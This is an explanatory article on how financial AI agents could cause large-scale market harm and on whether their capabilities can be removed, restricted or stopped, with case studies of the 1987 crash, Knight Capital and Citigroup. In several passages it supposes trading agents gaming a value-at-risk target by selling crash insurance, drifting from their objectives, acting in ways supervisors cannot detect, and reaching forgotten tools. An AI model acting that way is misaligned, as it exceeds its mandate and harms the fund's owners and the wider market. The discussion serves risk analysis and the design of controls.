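# AI agents in finance: unintended large-scale harm, and whether their capabilities can be removed or restricted

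## Financial AI agents and the ways to limit them

A financial AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a financial goal, such as keeping a fund's losses within bounds, with limited human direction. Banks, investment funds and individuals have begun to use such agents for work ranging from drafting research to hedging, trading and making payments. Much of what is known about large-scale failures in automated trading comes from software that trades on fixed instructions, which is decades older. Agents renew concern about such failures because they choose their own steps. They also raise the newer question of whether a firm, a model's developer or a regulator can remove or limit a capability once people rely on it. A capability here means something a system can do, whether or not anyone has allowed or requested it.

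### What risk managers do

Financial risk management means measuring possible losses and keeping them within set limits. Practitioners sort these losses by cause. Market risk is the chance that prices move against a firm's holdings. Credit risk is the chance that a borrower, or the other side of a trade, fails to pay. Liquidity risk is the chance that a firm runs short of cash or can sell its assets only by pushing their price down. Operational risk covers failures of people, procedures and systems, including faulty software. An AI agent that manages a firm's market risk is therefore itself an operational risk.

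Suppose a fund holds $800 million of shares that rise and fall with the stock index. Its risk managers set a limit of $20 million on the fund's value at risk, which is the loss they expect it to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If daily returns follow a bell curve, value at risk is 2.33 times the volatility (the standard deviation of the daily return) times the amount exposed. With volatility at 1% a day, that comes to $18.6 million, which is within the limit. Value at risk doesn't measure how large the loss could be on that one day in a hundred, so managers also run stress tests, in which they pick a severe shock and calculate the loss it would cause. A 20% fall in the index, for example, would cost this fund $160 million.

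A fund with too much exposure can sell shares, or it can hedge by taking a second position that gains when the first one loses. A common hedge for a share portfolio is to sell index futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for the value of the index at a later date, so the seller gains if the index falls. Selling futures is quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. It reduces the fund's market risk but adds some liquidity risk, because if the index rises, the fund must pay its losses on the futures in cash each day but receives no cash from the matching gain on its shares until it sells them.

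### From reporting a risk to acting on it

An agent could also do this job. Before the market opens, it reads the fund's positions and the latest prices and passes them to a risk calculator, which returns a value at risk of $18.6 million. This is below the $20 million limit, so the agent does nothing. By mid-morning, bad news has set prices swinging, and the calculator's estimate of volatility rises from 1% to 1.25%. Although the fund has bought no shares, its value at risk is now $23.3 million, which is over the limit. The agent compares the ways to reduce the risk and chooses futures as the cheapest. To get back to $20 million, it has to cut the fund's exposure to about $687 million, which means selling 454 contracts if each one covers $250,000 of shares. It sends the order, reads the confirmations, runs the calculation again and files a note for the risk manager.

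The agent works in a loop. The model writes out a step of reasoning and names a tool, such as the calculator or the order system; the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result; the model then writes the next step. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern ReAct, for "reason and act". It distinguishes agents from classical trading algorithms, which execute a predetermined strategy by fixed rules, and from generative models, which produce a forecast or a report when someone prompts them. An agent monitors the market continuously and adapts its strategy to pursue objectives that human managers have set. The paper's definition also includes learning and some autonomy in forming goals, so the hedging agent above, which works to one limit and picks among a few remedies, would be a borderline case.

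Under this arrangement, the fund loses the time to check a breach before trading. When software only reports a breach, a wrong number leads to a phone call, in which the risk manager can ask whether the data feed is broken, or whether the fund would rather raise the limit for a day than sell into a falling market. Software that acts on the breach may trade on a wrong number before anyone has looked at it. Unlike a report, the trade can also change what is being measured, because selling futures can move the price of the index.

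### How many firms have handed over authority

Two figures for the adoption of AI agents in finance differ by a factor of ten. The higher one comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 203 fintechs (younger, technology-led finance companies) and 149 traditional institutions. Of these firms, 52% said they were adopting "agentic AI", the industry's term for agents, including 57% of fintechs and 45% of traditional institutions.

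Of that 52%, 29% of firms were only running pilots and 23% had gone further. The report calls this "active adoption", while Cambridge Judge Business School's own news item, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as "already experimenting". The news item's wording is fairer, since more than half of the group were still piloting. The figure also counts any use of agents, so a trial agent that sorts invoices would count as much as one that trades. Most of the leading uses of AI in the survey were back-office work such as process automation and software engineering.

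Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), cited the lower figure, 5%, in the ECB's *Where AI risks meet* (2026), a speech she gave in Frankfurt on 1 October. According to The Brussels Times, this was the share of asset managers who said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Her source was very probably a survey of 131 managers that the consultancy Mercer ran in February and March. Wealth Professional's *Most asset managers are using AI* reports that 55% of them had AI in at least one investment process and 5% let it make autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions. If that 5% is a share of all 131, it amounts to six or seven firms. The number whose agents can trade alone may be smaller still, because the 5% also covers semi-autonomous recommendations.

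The two surveys can both be right, because an asset manager whose agent summarises company reports belongs in the 52% but not in the 5%.

European evidence also suggests that firms give AI limited authority. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) collected 728 responses in the third quarter of 2025. According to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*, 395 of those firms described 847 uses of AI, of which 87% were internal and 3% were for providing investment services. The sample is a poor guide to the largest trading houses. Slides from ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) show that firms in Portugal and Malta supplied 44% of the responses and that only 12% of respondents had more than 250 staff. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, judged that trading firms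 mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but added that this could change quickly.

Some observers think even the modest claims are inflated. Alexander and Xiao (2026) argue in *An agentic bank?* that adoption has no clear definition and that firms have no clear way to gauge the return, so readers should take the claims "with a pinch of salt". The Cambridge survey gives this view some support: 53% of firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI and still reported high maturity in generative and agentic systems, and 55% found the value of their AI hard to measure. Among Mercer's asset managers, only 8% reported measurable improvements in investment returns, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Mercer finds AI now used by majority of asset managers*. The low spending suggests that many of these agents do small jobs, though it does not prove that adoption is superficial, because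 a firm can rent a capable model cheaply.

The 5% is the more useful number for judging the danger to markets, because an agent without authority to trade cannot sell anything. It leaves out banks' own trading desks, specialist trading firms, and individuals who connect an agent to a brokerage account. The 52% is the share of firms that already have agents and could give them more authority. Lagarde accepted that the 5% may rise, according to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026), a Portuguese account of the speech.

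### How a hedge turns into an accident

According to ECO, Lagarde warned in the same speech that trading agents may act in ways their human supervisors do not intend and cannot detect. An agent able to sell index futures could do so in several ways.

An agent may have the wrong goal. For example, an instruction to keep value at risk under $20 million only approximates what the fund wants. The agent could meet that target by selling other investors insurance against a crash, which earns a little on most days and loses a fortune on a very bad one. Value at risk may barely change, because it ignores the size of the worst losses. Breeden raises the related possibility that an agent's objectives drift over time.

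The data may instead be wrong. Suppose a fault in the records counts every holding twice. The agent then finds $1.6 billion of shares where there are $800 million, and by the same arithmetic as before it sells 3,654 contracts instead of 454. The fund meant to trim its exposure, but it now has a bet of more than $110 million on a falling market. Deliberate tampering with the data can produce the same result. AFM's *AI in capital markets*, a risk overview from the Dutch markets regulator, lists "poisoned data" among the dangers to the whole system.

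Harm can also come from what other firms do, even when nothing is wrong inside the firm. If a hundred similar funds run similar agents, the same rise in volatility leads them to sell about 45,000 contracts, worth some $11 billion, in one morning. Suppose this pushes the index down 2% and volatility up to 1.5%. The fund that has just hedged now has a value-at-risk of about $23.5 million, which is over its limit again, so its agent sells more. Economists call this endogenous risk, meaning risk created by market participants' reactions rather than by outside events. Herding is when many traders take the same action at the same time and so reinforce a price move. Value-at-risk limits are not the only cause of such selling. Aldridge and colleagues describe trading agents that learn by trial and error from a score, the return divided by volatility, which leads them to cut exposure whenever volatility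 rises.

Whether such an episode stays small depends partly on speed, since a fast agent can finish selling before a person has read the first alert. It also depends on the size of the sale relative to the buyers present at that moment; 3,654 contracts might pass unnoticed on a calm day but move the price during a panic. The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers have warned, The Brussels Times reports, that firms relying on similar models could react alike to a shock. Many firms already share a supplier. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on outside developers' models, and 76% used OpenAI's. Firms with the same supplier may still trade differently, because they give their agents different data, instructions and limits. Trades are also hard to reverse. Exchanges cancel completed trades only in narrow cases of obvious error, so the best option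 for a fund that sold by mistake is usually to buy back at the current price.

### Removal, restriction and stopping

People often use "switching off" an agent's capability to mean removing it, restricting it, or stopping its use. Removal changes or deletes a system so that it can no longer perform the activity at all. Restriction leaves the capability in place but limits who may use it, for what, or how far. Stopping interrupts the activity for a time but leaves both the capability and the permission in place, so the activity can resume later. Each can happen in the model, in the firm's application (the software around the model, with its accounts and permissions), or across the market.

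| Level | Removal | Restriction | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer retrains the model until it cannot plan a futures trade, or deletes it | The developer trains it to refuse such requests, or serves only vetted customers | The provider suspends access |
| Firm's application | The fund takes out the connection to the futures exchange | The fund caps the agent at 500 contracts a day | A kill switch halts the agent's orders at once |
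| Market | The exchange withdraws the contract from trading | The exchange limits how many contracts one firm may hold | A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far |

Control over the model depends on where it runs. A provider that hosts a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every customer. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the trained parameters, and anyone who kept a copy can go on using it. Retraining a model to erase a skill, called unlearning, is also imprecise here, because planning futures trades draws on the same arithmetic and market knowledge as explaining them to a student.

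A much simpler option is for the fund to cut the agent's connection to the futures exchange. The agent can then no longer sell futures, but the model inside it keeps the skill to do so, and an engineer could restore the connection. This restriction may also achieve less than it appears to, because an agent that can still trade options, or funds that track the index, can build nearly the same position. A limit on the fund's total exposure would block more of these alternatives than a ban on one instrument.

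Requiring a person to approve every order would restore the lost pause, but Breeden thinks this is unlikely to be realistic for all agent actions. A kill switch can also cause problems. If it stops the agent after 200 of its 454 contracts have been sold, the fund is left only partly hedged and still over its limit.

Among the accidents described above, the 500-contract cap works well against bad data. It allows the correct order of 454 contracts and blocks most of the mistaken order of 3,654. It does little to stop an agent from pursuing a wrong goal through small trades, and it does nothing about the hundred funds, because each is under its own cap. Each fund's risk manager could check its agent that morning and find it working as designed. Only someone who can see many firms' orders together, such as an exchange or a regulator, could notice that they total 45,000 contracts.

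## Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

By October 1987, American pension funds and other institutions had put between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a method in which a computer model calculated how much stock a fund should hold at each level of the market. As prices fell, the funds sold. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. The fullest account comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. It had 60 days to investigate and access to records of individual trades.

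### A put option made from trades

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. An investor who owns shares and a put on them can lose only a limited amount, and still gains if the market rises. In 1976 Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, two American finance professors, began working out how a fund could get similar protection without buying a put.

Their method rests on option-pricing theory. At any moment a put gains a known fraction of a dollar for each dollar the shares lose, so a fund can copy the put by selling that fraction of its shares, or by selling index futures against them. The fraction rises from close to zero when share prices are far above the put's fixed price to close to one when they are far below it. A fund that copies the put therefore has to keep selling as prices fall and buying back as they rise.

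The seller of a real put option has already agreed to take the loss. Portfolio insurance imitates a put without such a seller, so it works only if the fund can find buyers at close to the last price every time its formula requires a sale.

Most firms that sold portfolio insurance traded futures, and several had no access to their clients' shares. The Task Force found that pension funds that used it typically held more stock than before, because they believed they could get out quickly if the market fell. The assets covered by portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987.

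### One fund, then many

A simplified version of the method, known as constant-proportion portfolio insurance, needs no option theory. The fund chooses a floor, which is the value it doesn't want its assets to fall below, and follows one rule:

stock held = 4 × (assets − floor)

Suppose the fund has assets of 100 and a floor of 80. The difference is 20, so it holds four times that, 80, in stock and the other 20 in cash. If the market falls 10%, the stock is worth 72 and the assets 92. The difference is now 12, so the fund sells 24 of stock to reach its new target of 48. For every dollar it loses, it sells three dollars of stock. The floor is safe unless the market drops by more than 25% before the fund can trade.

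The real formulas required sales of a similar size. According to the Task Force, a typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after the market fell 10%, compared with 24% here.

If only this fund follows the rule, its sale of 24 does not affect the price. Now suppose many identical funds follow it, and the price falls a further 1% for every 4 of stock that each fund sells. The first sale of 24 then lowers the price by 6%. Each fund's remaining 48 of stock is now worth 45.12, its assets are 89.12, and its target drops to 36.48, so it sells another 8.64. That lowers the price by a further 2.2%, so the rule requires a third sale. In a thinner market, where every 2 of sales lowers the price by 1%, the same rule makes the price fall much further.

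| | Each fund sells (deeper market) | Price then falls | Each fund sells (thinner market) | Price then falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 24.0 | 6.0% | 24.0 | 12.0% |
| Second round | 8.6 | 2.2% | 17.3 | 8.6% |
| Third round | 2.4 | 0.6% | 6.5 | 3.2% |
| Total fall after all rounds, with the original 10% | | 18% | | 31% |

Each fall in price equals the previous fall multiplied by three, by the stock each fund still holds, and by the price impact per unit sold. In the thinner market, this combined multiplier starts at 1.2, so the first round of selling lowers the price more than the original bad news did. The spiral ends because the multiplier shrinks as the funds sell their stock.

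The floor holds in both cases, but each fund finishes with about 88 in the deeper market and 83 in the thinner one. If none of them had followed the rule, the price would have fallen only 10% and each would have finished with 92. The example exaggerates in one respect, because it leaves out buyers who come in when shares look cheap.

### Five days in October

Share prices first fell for ordinary reasons. On Wednesday 14 October the American government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, which pushed up interest rates. Members of a congressional committee also moved to end tax benefits for financing takeovers, which drove down the shares of takeover candidates. By Friday's close the Dow had fallen by more than 250 points, or about 10%.

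At that point, under their own formulas, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion of stock, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday, and learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders understood the formulas, could see the insurers falling behind, and sold ahead of them in the hope of buying back at lower prices.

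| | Insurers' sales of futures | Share of futures volume, leaving out market makers | Insurers' sales of stock | Change in the Dow, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 October | $0.5bn | 14% | no figure | −95 |
| Thu 15 October | $1.0bn | 19% | $0.3bn | −57 |
| Fri 16 October | $2.1bn | 26% | $0.6bn | −108 |
| Mon 19 October | $4.0bn | 43% | $1.7bn | −508 |
| Tue 20 October | $2.8bn | 38% | $0.7bn | +102 |

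Most of this selling took place in Chicago, where the futures traded, and spread to shares in New York through index arbitrage. Arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper, the futures or the shares, and sell the other, so when the insurers drove futures down, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares. After about 2 p.m. on Monday, delays in the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system made many of them stop. Without those buyers, futures fell well below the level that share prices implied. That gap frightened off people who might have bought shares, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

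The insurers sold $5.8 billion on Monday, about 14% of the $41 billion traded on the two exchanges. That share understates their pressure on futures prices, because much of the $41 billion was dealers passing stock and futures back and forth. The futures exchange's own market makers sold $5.5 billion of contracts and bought $5.7 billion, so they absorbed almost none of the selling. The 43% in the table is a better measure of the pressure on futures prices. In the stock market, however, mutual funds meeting customer withdrawals sold more than the insurers did.

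Even so, the insurers sold less than their formulas required. The Task Force estimated that the formulas called for $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the whole episode, but the sales in its tables add up to about $14 billion, or $11 billion after subtracting what the insurers bought. In New York, the job of buying when nobody else would fell to specialists, dealers responsible for keeping trading orderly. They had at most $3 billion to spend on Monday morning. Each fund had planned as though it would be the only one selling, and the Task Force called the ease of selling that these plans assumed an "illusion of liquidity". It recommended coordinated trading halts, among other measures, and American exchanges adopted such halts, known as circuit breakers, the following year.

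### How much of the crash was the insurers' doing

Richard Roll, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubted that portfolio insurance had much to do with the crash. In *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), he compared 23 national stock markets. All fell that month, 19 of them by more than 20%. In local currency, only four fell less than the American market. Portfolio insurance was rare in most of these countries. The best predictor of how far a market fell was how closely it usually moved with the rest of the world. Roll concluded that computer-directed trading, if it had any effect, had made the decline smaller.

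The Task Force explained the falls abroad by saying that New York was so dominant that other markets were bound to follow it down. London was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, which weakens this explanation but doesn't refute it. New York had lost 10% between Wednesday and Friday, and London had missed Friday's trading because of a hurricane, so its fall on Monday could have been partly a delayed response to New York's losses. But New York's dominance doesn't explain why so many markets without portfolio insurance fell further than New York, which had most of it.

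Another objection is that sales of a few billion dollars were too small to wipe out a fifth of the value of American shares. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990), by Gérard Gennotte and Leland, answers this objection. Leland had helped to found a firm that sold portfolio insurance, so he was not neutral, but the argument counts against his own product. A fund that sells because of a formula is not reacting to bad news about the companies. Buyers who know this will treat the lower price as a bargain, but others may suspect that the seller has bad news, lower their estimate of what the shares are worth, and hold back. Modest selling can therefore cause a large fall if other investors mistake it for information. The same mistake could also spread a fall abroad if investors in other countries took New York's prices as news.

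Tuesday's trading offers more direct evidence. At 12.15 p.m. the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, which shut most of the insurers out of the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened just after 1 p.m. the insurers resumed selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But two other things may also have helped shares recover during the halt. Investors no longer saw the very low futures prices that had been discouraging them from buying shares, and several companies were announcing plans to buy back their own stock at around the same time. The futures price was also a noisy signal. The Chicago exchange's *Final Report* (1988) attributed some of the gap between futures and share prices to trading delays and late reporting of share prices. The exchange had an interest in that conclusion, but the Task Force also found that Monday morning's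 record gap was partly an illusion, because many shares hadn't yet opened and the index still included their Friday prices.

Prices over the following days allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall came from forced selling. If forced selling had caused all of it, the market should have returned to its old level once the selling stopped. The Dow fell from about 2,250 on Friday to 1,738 on Monday, then settled between 1,900 and 2,000, so it soon recovered something like a third to a half of Monday's loss. The insurers, and the traders selling ahead of them, probably caused the part that was recovered. The rest looks like investors lowering their view of what shares were worth, which fits Roll's worldwide pattern. The estimate is only a guide, because the buybacks also helped the recovery, as did a promise from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to supply cash to the financial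 system. Roll's monthly figures would barely show a plunge that reversed within days, so his evidence is easier to reconcile with the Task Force's than the two sides suggested.

### Risk from inside the market

The term endogenous risk comes from Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin (2002), who contrast it with exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside the financial system. They argue that endogenous risk does the greatest damage, and 1987 is one of their three examples. In the worked example above, the first 10% fall is exogenous, and the further fall of 8 points in the deeper market, or 21 in the thinner one, is endogenous.

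*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, 2024), a set of lecture slides, compares a financial hedge with an umbrella. Opening an umbrella has no effect on the rain, but selling futures to guard against a falling market can make the market fall. Ordinary risk models assume that hedging has no such effect. A value-at-risk calculation, for example, takes market volatility as given and ignores how the responses of the fund and others like it affect prices.

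The feedback can arise even when everyone acts sensibly. London's Millennium Bridge had to close two days after it opened in 2000 because it swayed alarmingly under the people crossing it. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics explains that small movements of the bridge led everyone to adjust their footing at the same moment, which was the right response for each person but made the movements larger.

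### What AI would change

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, compare portfolio insurance with how AI systems might act together. Their game theory argument starts from the choice every bank or fund faces when a shock hits. It can run, by selling assets and calling in loans, or stay, by holding on and perhaps buying. Running is a costly mistake if no crisis follows, and staying can destroy the firm if one does. The choice is dangerous because the more other firms run, the better it is to run too, and to run first. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse, one of the slowest, lost $5.5 billion.

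AI systems would make this choice better than people would, at least for the firms that own them. They would identify a small shock as harmless sooner and calm the market by staying in it. But they would also all leave the market sooner after a large shock. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect fewer small upsets but worse crises, and Danielsson thinks a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

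By Friday evening the insurers still had $8 billion left to sell, partly because they couldn't sell fast enough, and the Federal Reserve had Monday night to decide what to say before the market opened on Tuesday. Faster sellers might have sold the whole $12 billion by Friday, with no night or weekend to interrupt the selling. Danielsson adds that a firm's AI has more reason to run if it predicts that official help will arrive too late.

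The second change is that firms could end up responding alike without choosing to. In 1987 the funds sold together because they had chosen to buy much the same formula. Firms using AI could respond alike because they rent models from the same few developers and feed them data from the same few vendors. The systems wouldn't need to communicate. When one sells, the price moves, and the others treat the move as information and follow. Researchers have begun to test in simulated markets how strongly AI traders herd, but until there is more such evidence, this is the least certain part of the argument.

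Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) say it is almost impossible to specify in advance every objective that an AI system has to meet. The portfolio insurers' formulas, for example, did not cover what to do if everyone else was selling too. People partly made up for this. On Monday morning the largest insurance client saw how much it still had to sell and began selling shares directly as well as futures, then stopped selling shares at about 2 p.m. An AI agent could make such judgements too, and a capable one might make them better, but only if somebody had given it a goal beyond protecting the fund. Trust makes the problem worse. Danielsson points out that firms come to rely on AI because it performs well in normal times, though it has the least knowledge of extreme ones. Pension funds made a similar mistake in 1987 when they bought more stock because they had portfolio insurance.

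Danielsson and Uthemann say that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in the financial system: firms borrow heavily, want cash above all else when they are frightened, and can't see one another's positions. Their case is theoretical, as no financial crisis has yet tested it.

AI agents may be harder to deal with than portfolio insurance was, because their behavior is harder to predict. Two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, also draw the comparison with portfolio insurance, and according to Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis*, they warn that it is extremely hard to predict how generative AI systems will behave in extreme markets. In 1987, anyone who knew the insurers' formulas could estimate how much they had left to sell. Speculators used that knowledge against the insurers, but the same predictability meant that the insurers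 could have announced their sales beforehand. Buyers would then have known that no bad news lay behind the sales, and in Gennotte and Leland's model the price would have fallen much less. A fund that doesn't know what its agent will do can't make such an announcement.

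## Knight Capital's loss from retired code in 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million because its software ran a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier, whereas the portfolio insurers' models in 1987 had worked as intended. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The detailed account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

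### Power Peg

Knight sent orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares as it traded them and stopped when the count reached the size of the customer's order. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the program sent orders for 100 at a time, Power Peg stopped after five trades.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. Nothing activated Power Peg for the next seven years, but if something had, it would have kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

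The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight's engineers wrote code for it to replace the retired Power Peg code, and they reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to each order. A "yes" sent the order to the exchange's new program on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code. Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code onto Knight's eight servers in stages but missed one. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

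### Forty-five minutes

Knight's systems began sending automatic e-mails about the fault at 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The 97 e-mails mentioned SMARS and the error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened at 9.30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

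Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. The trades gave some other investors worse prices and others better ones. Because the purchases and sales were nearly equal in value, they probably moved the market as a whole very little, unlike the insurers' one-way selling in 1987.

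Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. The positions appeared in an account that Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account also held positions from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

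Knight left its technology team to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted repair, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers also had Power Peg on them, and orders with the flag were still arriving, so the orders began to activate it there as they had on the eighth server. The SEC gave no figure for how much this added to the loss.

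Reverting to the previous version is a common first response when new software fails. The old version had run for years without trouble only because no orders carried the flag, but that record gave the team reason to think reverting was safe. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but the SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do so.

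### Why disuse was not enough

Knight had stopped using Power Peg but left it, unrestricted, on servers that could trade. To remove it, Knight would have had to delete the code from every server and check that it was gone. Knight could also have given the new program its own flag. The missed server would then probably have failed to process the new orders, which would have cost Knight much less than trading without a limit.

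The SEC pointed to several simple precautions, such as a second technician's check, a retest in 2005, and connecting the e-mails to the firm's monitoring. These are easier to identify after an accident, but Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

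Disused functions could be more dangerous around an AI agent. Power Peg started only because a flag was reused and an update missed a server, but an agent chooses among the tools it can reach and might choose one its owners have forgotten. Removing a tool from the agent's instructions is not enough if the agent can still reach it. Reverting to an earlier version of the agent also risks reviving disused functions, as at Knight, if it restores old permissions. Knight's engineers could have searched each server for the Power Peg code, whereas a skill learned by an AI model is spread through its parameters.

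### Limits that reject an order

American law already required brokers to guard against this kind of accident. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires automatic checks before an order reaches the market:

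- A capital or credit threshold caps total exposure, for each customer and for the broker itself. The software must reject an order that would exceed the cap.
- Price and size checks reject orders that are too big or too far from a sensible price, whether one at a time or over a short period.
- A duplicate check rejects orders that look like repeats.

A size check on single orders would have missed Knight's fault, because each order was small. A duplicate check could have caught it, and a cap on total exposure almost certainly would have. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no software enforced it. The positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the trading within about a second. Knight might have needed a looser limit because the account had other uses,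 but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading in under a minute. The final loss was about 7% of the positions, and at that rate $100 million in positions would have lost about $7 million.

Most of Knight's checks came too early to catch the fault, because they examined orders before they entered SMARS, when they were still 212 ordinary customer requests. The SEC held that the rule required a check immediately before orders left for the market. Comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it would have exposed the fault at once.

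The rule also requires the broker to keep its financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive control", to review its controls every year, and to have its chief executive certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 but, because of a drafting error, certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. In its reviews, Knight had never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule, after losing 38 times that amount in the accident itself.

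### The kill switch in European law

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) explicitly requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Britain has kept its own version of the regulation, including the kill switch, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

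*Kill functionality* (2017), from the European regulator ESMA, allows a firm with several trading systems to meet the duty with a combination of switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

Cancelling orders alone would have done little for Knight. It would not have undone the millions of trades Knight had already made or stopped the faulty program from sending more orders. Article 14 separately requires arrangements to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Knight would have needed to shut down SMARS, and it lost an average of about $10 million for every minute it kept trading. Its staff would also have had to work out what to shut down, which is why the duty to trace each order to its source matters.

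The regulation therefore backs up the kill switch with automatic controls. One is an execution throttle, which disables a trading strategy after it has run a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on. A throttle on Power Peg could have ended the episode in seconds. Three other requirements correspond to weaknesses at Knight. Firms must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, have a designated person review each material change to a live trading system, and test every year that their systems can handle twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months.

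### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, a mistake at Citigroup's London brokerage tested many of these controls. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described the events in its *Final Notice* (2024).

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to hedge part of the exposure from a client's futures trade by selling $58 million of European shares. The order system had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

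The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down, so the system priced each unit at minus one dollar. The total came out as minus 58 million, which looked right. The system then produced 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible, and the trader overrode them without scrolling down. The basket also exceeded a $100 million warning level for total value, but this warning omitted the amount because of the missing data. A final window showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

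Citigroup called its limits "soft blocks" if a trader could override them and "hard blocks" if not. The hard blocks stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares and removed more than half of the basket by value. Other automatic controls stopped most of the rest.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
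| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times as much as intended, before the trader cancelled the order at 9.10 a.m., 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first trades, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The bank might have lost far more if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the day.

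The bank's monitoring teams did not help stop the sale. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. While the bank was selling, that desk phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why the market had dropped. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. About 20 minutes after the order had gone out, that team e-mailed a query. The trader found the mistake alone, after noticing that the bank had a growing bet on falling prices when it should have had one on rising prices, and needed several attempts to cancel the order.

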